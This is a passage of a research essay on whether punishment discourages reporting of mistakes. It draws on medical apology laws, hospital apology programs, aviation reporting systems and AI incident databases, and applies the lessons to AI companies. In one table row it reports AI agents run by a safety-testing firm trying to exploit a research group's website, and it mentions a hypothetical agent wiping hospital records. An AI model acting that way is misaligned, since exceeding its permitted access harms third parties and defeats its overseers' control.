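The insurer's records also included errors that doctors had voluntarily reported before any patient asked for money. These reports are closer to a measure of candor, but McMichael and colleagues left them out because they were voluntary, as the 2016 draft explains. An increase in such reports after a state passed an apology law would be some evidence of greater candor, although telling an insurer is easier than telling a patient.

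Research on the disclosure of medical errors relies mostly on doctors' accounts of their own behavior. In a 2012 survey discussed in *Will patient sue if you apologize*, 20% of doctors said fear of a lawsuit had stopped them from fully disclosing an error to a patient.

Garavalia (2021), in *Do Harm Severity and Incident Apparentness Influence Physicians' Willingness to Disclose*, gave Minnesota doctors descriptions of medical errors and asked how likely they would be to tell the patient. The estimated probability of being "highly likely" to disclose was 0.95 when the error was readily apparent, 0.72 when it was somewhat apparent and 0.66 when it wasn't readily apparent. The probability stayed high regardless of the severity of the harm or the risk of a malpractice suit.

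Only 18% of the doctors Garavalia contacted replied, and those who did may have been unusually honest or may have wanted to look honest. Garavalia acknowledges that they might not do what they said they would. Even so, a doctor trying to look good would claim to disclose everything, and many of these doctors admitted that they would disclose less when the patient was less likely to find out. All of them were licensed in one state, so the survey can't show whether an apology law would make a difference. None of these studies measured how often doctors told patients about errors before and after a state passed an apology law.

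### Hospitals that apologize and pay

A communication-and-resolution program is a hospital policy of telling patients about injuries, investigating them and explaining what happened. If the hospital was at fault, it apologizes and offers compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Apology laws protect these conversations but, unlike the programs, don't require them or provide compensation. Some researchers still group the two together. For example, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, a review of ways to reduce complaints against doctors, treats them as a single kind of intervention.

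The best-known program began at the University of Michigan Health System in July 2001 and was fully in place by February 2003. If its investigation finds an error, the hospital admits fault and offers payment. Otherwise, it defends itself vigorously. In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) studied 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007.

| Measure | Before | After |
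| --- | --- | --- |
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

The hospital's total liability costs fell by 59% as a share of its revenue. Michigan had no apology law at the time, so the hospital's apologies could be used in court.

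The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during its later years. In 1994, the state had also capped some damages and made it harder to sue. The hospital's insurance forecasters had expected its claims rate to stay about the same, but it ended up more than 25% lower. That suggests the program helped, though a forecast is weaker evidence than a comparison with a similar hospital that had no program. Several of the study's authors also worked for the health system.

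The number of paid claims also fell, from about 53 a year before the program to 32 afterwards. Kachalia and colleagues suggest several harmless explanations, such as fewer injuries and patients who were satisfied with an honest explanation, but acknowledge that the fall may raise doubts about whether the hospital disclosed every error. *How Medical Apology Programs Harm Patients* (2013) makes a broader case against such programs. A hospital that investigates itself has an interest in finding that it did nothing wrong, and a patient without a lawyer may not know whether its offer is fair.

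Michigan also provides some evidence about candor inside the hospital. Staff reported 2,660 incidents to risk managers in the 2001 fiscal year and 15,650 in 2008. Linking these reports to a program that tells patients about errors evidently didn't scare staff into silence. However, the program may not have caused the increase, since reports had already risen from 360 in 1998 to 2,622 in 2000.

Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, followed 989 events at Massachusetts hospitals between 2013 and 2015. Only 5% led to claims or lawsuits. 9% qualified for compensation; most of the others did not because the hospitals judged that the care had met the proper standard. The median payment was $75,000. Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology* contrasts this with a national median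 of about $225,000 for patients who won malpractice lawsuits. The comparison makes the program look better than it should, because patients with severe injuries are more likely to go to court.

These hospitals also made changes that could benefit other patients, such as new labels for high-risk drugs and electronic tags for surgical sponges. Injured people often say they want proof of change, and measures like these might provide it. But Fierce Healthcare's *Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims* points out that nobody has established that the programs make patients safer overall.

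The second Massachusetts study, unlike Michigan's, had a comparison group. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared four hospitals that adopted a program with similar ones that didn't. Trends in new claims and legal costs improved at some of the four. Most other outcomes didn't change significantly, and no hospital did worse.

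LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program*, reported three serious flaws in the statistics. Yitshak-Sade, Kachalia and colleagues (2023) defended the work in a reply but, according to LeCraw and colleagues' rejoinder, also said they hadn't intended a causal analysis. The dispute weakens the case that these programs reduce claims. LeCraw does not oppose them and had earlier found fewer claims and lower legal costs after a Tennessee health system introduced one.

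### Why disclosure could still create claims

In 2007 Studdert and colleagues modeled what would happen if hospitals routinely disclosed injuries, and concluded that liability costs could rise. Their reasoning is similar to McMichael's. Many patients who could sue never do, often because they don't know about the error, and they would learn of it through disclosure.

Whether disclosure increases or reduces claims depends on how many victims already know about the error. Suppose, using invented proportions, that errors injure 100 patients and half of those who know about the error would sue. Disclosure persuades half of the patients who would have sued against it, but a tenth of those who hadn't known decide to make a claim.

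| Patients who already know | Claims without disclosure | Claims with disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 5 + 8 = 13 |
| 60 | 30 | 15 + 4 = 19 |

Disclosure increases claims from 10 to 13 when 20 patients already know about the harm, but reduces them from 30 to 19 when 60 already know, even though an apology is equally persuasive in both cases.

Michigan's experience counts against the more pessimistic forecasts. Kachalia and colleagues included claims that began with the hospital's own disclosure, so a large number of such claims would have raised the total. But if the hospital didn't disclose every error, its record can't show what full disclosure would cost.

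Few hospitals have been willing to test whether apology and repair programs work. *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* (2025) notes that hospitals don't implement the programs consistently and have no standard way to measure them. In *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) write that honesty with patients has been difficult to make routine, even after 25 years of effort. They blame both the complexity of hospital care and human nature, since people who have made a mistake tend to stay quiet and hope the matter passes.

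### Victims who don't know an AI was involved

People harmed by AI systems often know even less than patients do. If a hiring model wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant may see only a rejection email. The Philadelphia police didn't know for months that a false homicide tip they had received came from an AI model. These victims are in much the same position as the non-surgeons' patients, so a company that is candid about the harm could prompt claims that nobody would otherwise have made.

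Hugging Face already knew about the break-in, so all it learned from OpenAI's announcement was who was responsible. The doctors in Garavalia's study were most willing to disclose errors that patients could see. If AI companies behave the same way, they will be more willing to admit to break-ins than to wrongly rejecting job applicants, who may never learn of the error.

Apology laws would give AI companies little protection. Most cover only health care. In 2011 Ho and Liu counted six states whose laws applied to every industry, including California, where many AI companies are based. They classified California's law as partial, meaning a developer there could safely say it was sorry about a customer's lost files, but not that it had skipped the test that would have caught the problem. Because apology laws restrict evidence in lawsuits, they also don't stop customers from leaving or investors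 from selling.

A large AI developer could copy Michigan's program more easily than it could rely on an apology law. Michigan owned its insurer, employed nearly all its doctors and usually settled in its own name, so it could admit an error without the consent of an outside insurer or an individual doctor. A large developer can also pay claims itself and keep its engineers' names out of the settlement. A small company that uses another developer's model is more like a small medical practice, which has to negotiate with an insurer before it can promise anything. The company also may not know why the model failed.

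The number of victims could make such a program much more expensive for AI companies. A medical error usually injures one patient, but a faulty model can make the same mistake thousands of times. Paying $1,000 to each of 100,000 wrongly rejected applicants would cost $100 million, and the company would first have to identify them. A developer that expects to pay that much may prefer not to look for the people it harmed.

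An AI incident can also anger millions of people who weren't harmed by it, whereas a hospital can often settle an error privately with one family. Even after an AI company compensates its victims, the public may still want somebody punished, which is one way the "satisfaction gap" could persist after a good apology.

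## What happened to reporting in aviation and hospitals when punishment changed

Aviation has counts of reports from before and after the rules changed, which the research on apology laws lacks. These counts come from Denmark, the United States and the Netherlands, where the risk of admitting a mistake rose or fell sharply for pilots or air traffic controllers. Hospitals have borrowed many of aviation's ideas, but researchers there have mostly asked staff how they feel about reporting errors and have seldom counted the reports.

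### How Denmark lost half its reports and got them back

Danish pilots who reported safety problems used to have little legal protection. The press could obtain their reports on request, and pilots who had broken aviation law risked prosecution, according to Denmark's paper for an international conference, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

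In 1997 the country's freedom of information act forced the civil aviation authority to disclose the reports' contents. According to a talk by one of the authority's directors, Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, airlines complained and the accident investigation board stopped giving the authority supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

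Reporting fell sharply when the authority could no longer keep reports private, rather than after a prosecution. The threat of prosecution had existed all along. Its effect is hard to separate completely from that of publicity, though, because a prosecutor can read anything the press can.

Air traffic controllers were also holding back. When two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, controllers call it a loss of separation. By 2000, people throughout Danish aviation were worried that controllers weren't reporting these events because they feared sanctions, especially when they were partly at fault. The chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee asked to hear more. In 2001 Parliament voted unanimously for a new system, which came into force that August. It had three main rules:

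- Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report certain events, and failing to do so is an offense.
- The authority must keep the reports confidential and use them only to improve safety. Leaking one is also an offense.
- The state can't prosecute people on the basis of reports they have filed.

The protection has limits. According to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, people must report within 72 hours, and the law doesn't protect them if the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. An employer can still retrain a controller or withdraw some duties for safety reasons, but not as punishment.

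The law also relies on pilots and controllers often seeing the same event. If a controller's mistake brings two planes too close together, the pilots have to report it, and the controller keeps the protection only by reporting it too. Denmark therefore reduced the penalty for disclosing mistakes and made mistakes more likely to be discovered. Both changes favor coming forward in the disclosure model described earlier.

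The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002. About 69% were about flight operations and 24% about air traffic control, with the rest covering technical faults and airports. Flight reports had risen by more than 75% compared with the old system. Reporting continued at an average of 308 reports a month until March 2007, by which time the authority had received 20,722.

The authority didn't say which year it used as the baseline for the 75% increase. If it was 1998, when reports were at half their 1996 level, the increase would have brought them back to only about 88% of that level. The law would then have undone most of the damage from 1997 without making people more candid than they were before.

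Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide written by people from airlines, regulators and unions, gives figures for Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company. After a year of the new system, reports of losses of separation had roughly tripled, from 15 the year before to between 40 and 50. Total reports rose from 15 to 980, but most of the 980 were about things controllers hadn't previously reported, which could be as minor as a small deviation from procedure. The guide dates the law to 2002 instead of 2001, so it is unclear exactly which years it compares.

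Nobody can tell from these figures which of the three rules mattered most, because they all took effect together. Naviair also set up a new investigation department, let controllers report electronically and told them what its investigators had found. Some of the increase may have come from controllers who had never been afraid but had thought reporting was pointless or too much trouble.

The authority learned from the reports of many cases in which an aircraft could have strayed onto a runway, and analysts traced the problem mainly to leisure flights at one airport with a complicated layout. The authority started a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reports of private aircraft straying onto runways rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell every year, to 9 in 2006. Christensen calls this a gradual improvement. It probably was, since reporting in general held up, but pilots may also have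 become less inclined to report this mistake once the authority was campaigning against it.

### The American near-miss amnesty

The United States had offered immunity much earlier and then withdrawn it. In the 1960s, pilots often didn't report near misses in the air because they feared that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, would punish them for breaking its rules. According to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), from January 1968 the agency would take no action against anyone involved in a reported near miss, even if the report revealed a violation. It would also keep the report and the names from the public if the reporter asked in writing.

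The FAA ended the immunity on December 31, 1971. The agency's official chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), says that later data had confirmed the first year's findings and that the FAA saw no need to continue. According to McKenzie and Shughart, in *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*, reported near misses had averaged 1,620 a year under the immunity. In 1972, 231 were reported, a fall of 86%.

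Most of the missing near misses must have gone unreported, since flying is unlikely to have become seven times safer overnight. Fear of punishment is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one. The FAA had been inviting pilots to report as part of a study, and may have asked less often once it had the data it wanted. McKenzie and Shughart warn that the count also depended on how many staff the FAA had to handle reports and how much attention the press and Congress were paying.

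The same statistics later showed that a count of reports can be badly misleading. After the government fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers during a strike in 1981, the FAA often cited a decline in near-miss reports as evidence that flying was as safe as before. *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress (Moore, 1987), describes how a consumer group obtained the raw reports and found that many had never reached the FAA's database. Near misses had been rising throughout this period, and the agency then raised its figures from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984.

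The FAA found no statistical correlation between near-miss reports and midair collisions. In 1985, pilots and crews reported 758 near misses, but there were 24 midair collisions, the second-lowest total in 20 years. The increase in Danish reports therefore gave the authority more to learn from, but it doesn't show whether flying in Denmark became safer or more dangerous.

### Why pilots report to NASA

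In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. The FAA responded the next year with a program to collect reports of safety problems, but few pilots took part. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes this partly to distrust from an earlier FAA study of near misses. Pilots' groups believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out some of the data they had provided.

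In 1976 the FAA brought in the space agency, NASA, as an "honest broker." NASA had aviation experts but no power to punish pilots. Under the original rules of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, it handled a report as follows:

1. NASA checked whether the report described a crime or an accident. If so, it sent the report, with the name still attached, to the Justice Department or the accident investigators, and a copy to the FAA.
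2. An analyst read every other report and phoned the reporter if anything was unclear. About 16% of reports needed a call.
3. NASA detached the strip with the reporter's name and returned it as proof of filing. It also removed anything else that could identify the person, aiming to finish within 72 hours.
4. NASA entered the anonymous version into a computer, which it searched for trends, and destroyed the original after 45 days.

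Analysts could therefore ask follow-up questions, but after a few days no name remained for the FAA to demand. NASA also gave airlines some protection by keeping their names and the make and model of aircraft out of the database, as aviation organizations had requested.

People who filed a report within five days of an event also got a waiver of FAA discipline, and the waiver covered everyone else involved. It didn't apply to crimes or accidents, or to pilots who had been reckless or grossly negligent or had deliberately broken the rules. The FAA couldn't use a report to discipline those pilots, but it could act on evidence it had found elsewhere.

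In 1979 the FAA's own administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing the waiver, which Bond called "blanket immunity," because it was interfering with enforcement. Pilots' organizations protested, a congressional subcommittee took an interest, and Bond accepted a compromise.

An official evaluation that year credited the waiver with much of the system's success, but it relied on opinions. The aviation groups that praised the system represented people the waiver protected, while the FAA's own responses were mostly negative. The system did have some practical results. For example, NASA's alerts led one major airport to resurface a runway that was slippery in the rain and prompted corrections to outdated charts.

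The failure of the FAA's own program suggests that who receives a report matters, as well as what leniency they promise. Dekker and Laursen found something similar when operators began reporting to colleagues instead of to their managers. An AI regulator that can fine developers might therefore get fewer voluntary reports than an agency without that power, even if both promised the same leniency.

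The American and Danish systems both protect people who report near misses or incidents without serious consequences, but they exclude accidents. As with the EPA's Audit Policy, there is therefore less evidence about the events that make people angriest. If an AI agent had already wiped a hospital's records, an engineer working under similar rules would probably get no protection for explaining why.

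American air traffic controllers have their own nonpunitive reporting program, which collected more than 165,000 reports between 2010 and 2019, according to AIN (2019), an aviation news service. After Swiss courts convicted controllers, the controllers' union cited the program and warned that punishment makes people withhold information. But without a count from before 2010, we can't tell how many of those reports depended on the promise of no punishment.

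### The prosecution of three Dutch controllers

The best evidence about criminal prosecution comes from a near-collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on December 10, 1998. A Delta Air Lines jet was speeding down a runway in poor visibility when the pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across in front of them and managed to stop. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* explains that the tow truck driver's radio messages had been unclear. An assistant controller had told the trainee in charge of the runway where the assistant thought the truck was.

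Dutch authorities prosecuted three air traffic controllers in 2000, and a court convicted them in 2002. According to Flight International, incident reports from Dutch controllers fell by half after the prosecution. LVNL (2024), the country's air traffic control agency, writes that reports "tumbled" after the convictions. Because the accounts differ on timing, it isn't clear whether the charges or the verdict discouraged reporting more.

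An official at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, told Flight International that there had been no similar fall across Europe. That makes a cause that affected controllers everywhere less likely. It also suggests that the fear didn't spread much beyond the Netherlands, although Europe's shared reporting program was too new to say for certain.

This is one case, and the figures come from LVNL, the agency that employed the controllers and wanted the law changed. LVNL calls it one of the few reported cases of a prosecution harming safety reporting at an air traffic control agency. People claim that prosecution discourages reporting much more often than they present evidence for it.

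The Dutch then negotiated protections that have been in use since 2007. The state won't prosecute people for an honest mistake that it knows about only because they reported it. Prosecutors can still act in cases of intent or gross negligence. They can't use a report as evidence against the person who wrote it, but they can use it against others. They also meet aviation representatives four times a year to discuss where gross negligence begins, which partly answers Dekker's question about who draws the line. Someone who thinks prosecutors have been too lenient can ask a court to order a prosecution.

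Dutch commercial aviation has had no prosecutions for more than ten years. LVNL says it now has an excellent reporting culture but gives no figures, so the evidence that reporting recovered is weaker than the evidence that it fell.

New Zealand's experience suggests that a regulator's leniency may not be enough to encourage reporting. By 2004, its aviation authority had reserved punishment for recklessness for four years, but the law still allowed it to punish carelessness. According to the Global Aviation Information Network, the authority believed this was why many people in aviation hesitated to report mistakes. Leniency that depends on who is in charge may not reassure people whose careers are at stake.

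European law now recognizes just culture explicitly. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* compares an online survey of 539 pilots based in Europe with an earlier survey in Australia, where pilots don't have the same legal backing.

| | European pilots | Australian pilots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted their airline's just culture | 84% | 57% |
| Had failed to report, or had under-reported, safety information | 33% | 53% |

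We would expect this difference if legal protection worked, but according to the study, nobody knows whether the law explains it. The two groups may also differ in their airlines, unions or willingness to admit things in a survey. Even with legal protection, a third of the European pilots had withheld something.

### Nurses, doctors and the fear of prosecution

Fear of blame is common in hospitals. In 2011, a state nurses' association surveyed nurses after a nurse's fatal dosing error in Washington State drew wide coverage. Half thought an error would count against them, and nearly a third said that punishment and managers' reactions made them hesitate to report one. Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024) cite these figures in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, a study of a later case.

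In 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was supposed to give a 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey, the sedative Versed. She took vecuronium, a drug that causes paralysis, from an automated cabinet by mistake, and Murphey died. Vaught reported the error promptly, and the hospital fired her eight days later. Prosecutors charged her in 2019.

In March 2022 a jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. Just culture normally reserves punishment for recklessness, so the jury convicted her for conduct that a hospital following Marx's approach might have handled with coaching. Prosecutors saw her conduct as more serious and listed 17 "egregious actions, and inactions," including ignoring obvious signs that she had the wrong drug.

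After RaDonda Vaught's conviction, many people predicted that nurses would stop reporting their errors. KFF Health News' *Why Nurses Are Raging and Quitting After the RaDonda Vaught Verdict* reports that three professional bodies, including the American Nurses Association, called the conviction a "dangerous precedent." Linda Aiken, a professor of nursing, said that safety depends on nurses admitting when they almost gave the wrong drug, and that "nobody is going to say that now." Scott Shelp, a nurse in California, supported the conviction and argued that nurses who would hide their errors don't belong in the profession. His argument is weaker because hospitals have no reliable way to identify those nurses.

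Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one hospital in the months after the verdict. All of them thought the publicity might affect how promptly nurses reported errors. Some had faced discipline or threats of discipline for minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they hadn't reported them. Some also said they would no longer accept a doctor's spoken orders and would wait for written ones, even if this delayed treatment. Fear of prosecution could therefore harm patients even if nurses kept reporting their errors.

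The study is good evidence that the verdict frightened these eight nurses, but they were volunteers, and some had heard about it from other participants. They described what they expected nurses to do, and the researchers didn't check how many errors anyone had reported. The professional bodies and Aiken were also making predictions. A researcher could measure the effect by comparing the number of errors reported per patient before and after March 2022, preferably both in Tennessee and in states farther away. The pandemic would complicate the comparison because it was causing staff shortages at the same time.

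In 2024 Kentucky became the first state to respond to the Vaught case by protecting health workers from criminal liability for unintentional errors. This allows another test of whether fear of prosecution was keeping many nurses quiet. If it was, error reports should have risen more in Kentucky than in neighboring states.

Doctors in Britain often mention Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee pediatrician whom a jury convicted of manslaughter by gross negligence in 2015 over the death of a six-year-old boy. For *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?*, Tasker, Jones and Brake (2023) interviewed 13 doctors, five medical students and two managers at an English hospital trust. Four of them brought up the case when explaining their fear of being made scapegoats.

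The researchers also sat in on five meetings where staff reviewed deaths and safety incidents. Participants avoided names and looked for problems in the organization, much as just culture recommends. But junior doctors rarely attended such meetings, and most of the junior doctors and students didn't know how the trust handled incidents. Only three of the 20 people interviewed had heard of just culture. Staff may have been afraid even if the trust treated them fairly, because they knew more about a famous prosecution than about how their own employer handled incidents. An AI company could have the same problem if its engineers have read about Joseph Sullivan's conviction but have never seen an internal investigation.

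Fear is also only part of why staff stay silent. In a survey of staff across the National Health Service cited by Tasker and colleagues, 25.1% didn't feel secure raising concerns about unsafe care, and 40.6% weren't confident that their employer would act on those concerns.

### Testing just culture in hospitals

If just culture works as Marx and Dekker say, a hospital that adopts it should receive more reports, and more informative ones. *From blame to learning* (Badran, Khalifa and colleagues, January 2026), a study at a hospital in Cairo, seems to show this. The researchers taught just culture to 70 head nurses in eight sessions over a month, covering subjects such as the difference between error and recklessness and how to give feedback without blame. They surveyed 400 staff nurses before and after the program.

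| Staff nurses' average score | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staying silent about problems (9 to 45) | 31.8 | 19.7 |
| How often they report errors (1 = never, 3 = always) | 1.45 | 2.30 |

These are very large changes for a month of classes that the staff nurses didn't attend. But the study had no control group, so the changes may have had other causes, such as the hospital's work to meet new national standards for patient safety. The study also measured reporting with a questionnaire instead of counting reports, and nurses who knew their bosses had just taken a course on encouraging people to speak up had a reason to say they now did.

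The published results also contain errors. After the program, scores on the five parts of the reporting questionnaire add up to 16.6, not 17.6 as the paper reports, and the breakdown of head nurses' knowledge accounts for only 50 of the 70. Neither error would change the overall result, but both are reasons not to rely on the precise figures.

The wider research has a similar gap. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies, published since 2021, of how hospitals treat staff after something goes wrong. Staff generally had less distress and recovered better when the organization supported them and its culture was nonpunitive. Forty of the studies measured distress or recovery, but only one measured anything to do with disclosure. None followed staff over time to see whether they reported more incidents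 or near misses.

The review covers only recent research in English and focuses on staff who had been involved in an incident, so it could have missed relevant studies of reporting systems. Still, little of the research it covers has tested the main practical claim for just culture, which is that treating staff decently after a mistake makes hospitals better informed. Treating them decently is worth doing for its own sake, and the evidence that it reduces their distress is fairly consistent, although most of it can't establish cause.

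The University of Michigan, whose apology program came up earlier, is one of the few hospitals that counted reports. But it changed how it treated both patients and staff, so we can't tell how much of the rise in reports came from punishing people less.

### How much each cost discourages reporting

The evidence differs a great deal between the four costs that people in aviation and medicine worry about most.

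| Cost | Best count of reports | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discipline by a regulator | US near-miss reports fell 86% when immunity ended | The FAA may also have stopped encouraging reports |
| Publicity | Danish reports fell by half after their forced release | Publicity also made prosecution easier |
| Prosecution | Dutch controllers' reports fell by half | One case, with figures from the controllers' employer |
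| Lawsuits | None | The evidence comes mostly from interviews and surveys |

The evidence that punishment discourages reporting is strongest for discipline by a regulator. The sudden, very large fall in American near-miss reports came when the FAA withdrew a specific promise. The effect of discipline by employers is harder to assess, since the operators Dekker and Laursen studied said that escaping it wasn't their main reason for reporting more.

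Arguments about punishment usually give too little attention to publicity. Reporting in Denmark collapsed without any new fine or criminal charge, and the remedy included making it illegal to release the reports. The authority still publishes an annual summary with the names removed, but a Danish passenger can't use the reports to find out which airline had a particular problem. Many people would find the same secrecy hard to accept from an AI company.

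The Dutch case makes it plausible that prosecution discourages reporting, and the reactions to the Vaught and Bawa-Garba cases show how widely fear of prosecution can spread. In medicine, however, the effect on reporting is still a prediction. Prosecutions of nurses and doctors for honest mistakes are rare, so most of any drop in reporting would have to come from the publicity they attract.

Of the consequences that might discourage reporting, lawsuits have the least evidence from report counts, but they are not necessarily the least important. The data-breach lawyers described earlier openly told investigators not to write things down. Aviation provides little evidence on this because its reporting systems mainly protect individuals from the state, and individual pilots seldom pay when an airline loses a lawsuit.

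Nearly all of these figures also describe the behavior of employees rather than companies. They give an AI developer good reason to protect engineers who report near misses, and a regulator good reason to keep those reports confidential. They offer much less support for sparing the developer itself from punishment, and almost none after its system has hurt someone.

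## What AI incident databases record and who fills them

In aviation and hospitals, incident reports usually come from the people involved. The best-known AI incident databases get most of their reports from journalists, so they are a good guide to which failures make the news but reveal little about whether companies admit their failures.

### Three databases built on news

*Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database (AIID) had been collecting data for eight years, so it started in about 2018. It began at the Partnership on AI, a group that technology companies fund and govern jointly with nonprofits. A separate organization, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it.

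*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes how the AI Incident Database (AIID) was modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board's public database of aviation accidents and on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which gives each publicly known software vulnerability a number so that everyone can refer to the same one. McGregor hoped that someone designing video recommendations for children, for example, would look up how YouTube Kids had recommended inappropriate videos. Unlike the safety board, which sends investigators to find out what happened, AIID depends on what others have published.

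Anyone can send AIID a link to a published report. Editors check that it describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, then group all reports of the same event under one number. They keep a separate category, "issues," for dangers that haven't yet led to such an event. AIID had 1,460 incidents by mid-2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

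The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository grew out of a list that Charlie Pownall, a reputation management specialist, had put online by 2020. It also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them, but it accepts controversies as well as incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted 905 entries in May 2024, when AIID had 657. AIAAIC defines an incident as something that "becomes public", so a failure that a company keeps secret doesn't count.

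The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, had a monitor running by March 2024. It relies on news articles rather than submissions. Software gathers the articles, and language models sort the events in them into incidents, hazards and everything else. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. One of the hazards was Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed ban on Chinese data center parts. The monitor can count an event twice if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

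In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined all three databases and removed duplicates and stories in which AI hadn't harmed anyone. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC and the other 6,129 only from the OECD.

A small number of people and publications supply most of this material. By May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of AIID's incidents, and The Guardian was the largest single source of reports. *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, examined nine collections of AI incidents and security flaws as they stood in June 2025. Only three took direct submissions, and only one used anonymous reports.

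### Looking for self-reports

Nobody appears to have counted how many entries in these databases began with a report from the developer or deployer. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) come closest in *From Incidents to Insights*. They examined 962 AIID incidents, including 48 for which editors had tagged at least one report as an official response from the company responsible. Most of the tagged reports were something else, such as a victim's reaction or a quote a journalist had obtained from the company.

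Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Microsoft published one after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, and the operator of a security robot published another after the robot ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping center. The companies could hardly have denied the incidents, and they didn't explain what they had learned or what they would do differently. The statements were also responses to the incidents and may not have been how anyone first heard of them.

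Allmendinger and colleagues found that, among 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the companies mentioned only 33 in those filings. But the filings are for investors, and a company could have disclosed an incident elsewhere.

In mid-November 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database displayed one report for each of five new entries. These reports are a very small sample of the sources for recent entries.

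| Incident | Who published the report |
| --- | --- |
| AI agents run by a safety-testing firm tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research group | Epoch AI, the target |
| A fake video showed a Slovenian surgeon promoting a parasite remedy | The surgeon's professional body |
| A self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan | The city, which was running the trial |
| Researchers at Weill Cornell Medicine used patient data in AI tools without authorization | Weill Cornell Medicine |
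| A Taiwanese romance scam used voice-changing software | A news agency |

Two of the five reports came from the deployer. Five entries are too few to estimate a rate, and the report each entry displays may not have been the first. But both deployers would have struggled to keep the incidents quiet. The bus crashed on its first day of service with passengers on board, and US privacy law generally requires hospitals to notify patients of data breaches.

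The share of self-reports would be low even if every company were candid, because many entries are about people who misuse AI and are unlikely to report themselves. Of the 148 entries AIID added between May and July 2026, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) put 64 in groups for scams, influence operations and synthetic sexual images. A fairer measure would count only failures that a company could have reported as its own.

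### Which harms get in

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database:

1. Somebody can detect the harm.
2. Somebody recognizes that AI played a part.
3. A record of it survives.
4. The record reaches somebody who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition.

Losses compound from one filter to the next. If each filter let through half the harms that reached it, fewer than 2% would get into the database. Fear of blame mainly affects the third and fourth filters, where a company decides what to write down and whom to tell.

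Some harms are much more likely than others to be recorded in incident databases. A fatal robotaxi crash is sudden and visible, and regulators investigate it. Bias in a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain neighborhoods may go unnoticed, because no single applicant can see the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone would report.

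Famous companies also attract more coverage. Richards and colleagues found that large technology companies had developed or deployed the system in 35% of AIID's incidents. Some of this may reflect real harm, since these companies have an enormous number of users. But a journalist is more likely to write about a mistake by Google than about the same mistake by an unknown software supplier.

Near misses are probably the biggest omission. In hospitals they greatly outnumber harmful events, but in mid-2026 the OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and only 5,312 hazards. Many of those hazards weren't near misses, since the monitor also includes warnings about what AI might do in future. AIID accepts near misses, such as an early entry about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, but a dangerous test that an engineer stops in time rarely makes the news.

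The databases also contain little about technical causes. Journalists can describe what a system did, but they usually can't inspect its code or logs. The self-driving Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg is an exception. Richards and colleagues describe a study that identified 24 sources of risk in it, partly because official investigators had published their findings. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and deployers can collect the most complete data on their own systems but have poor incentives to share what they find.

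### Why more entries don't mean more incidents

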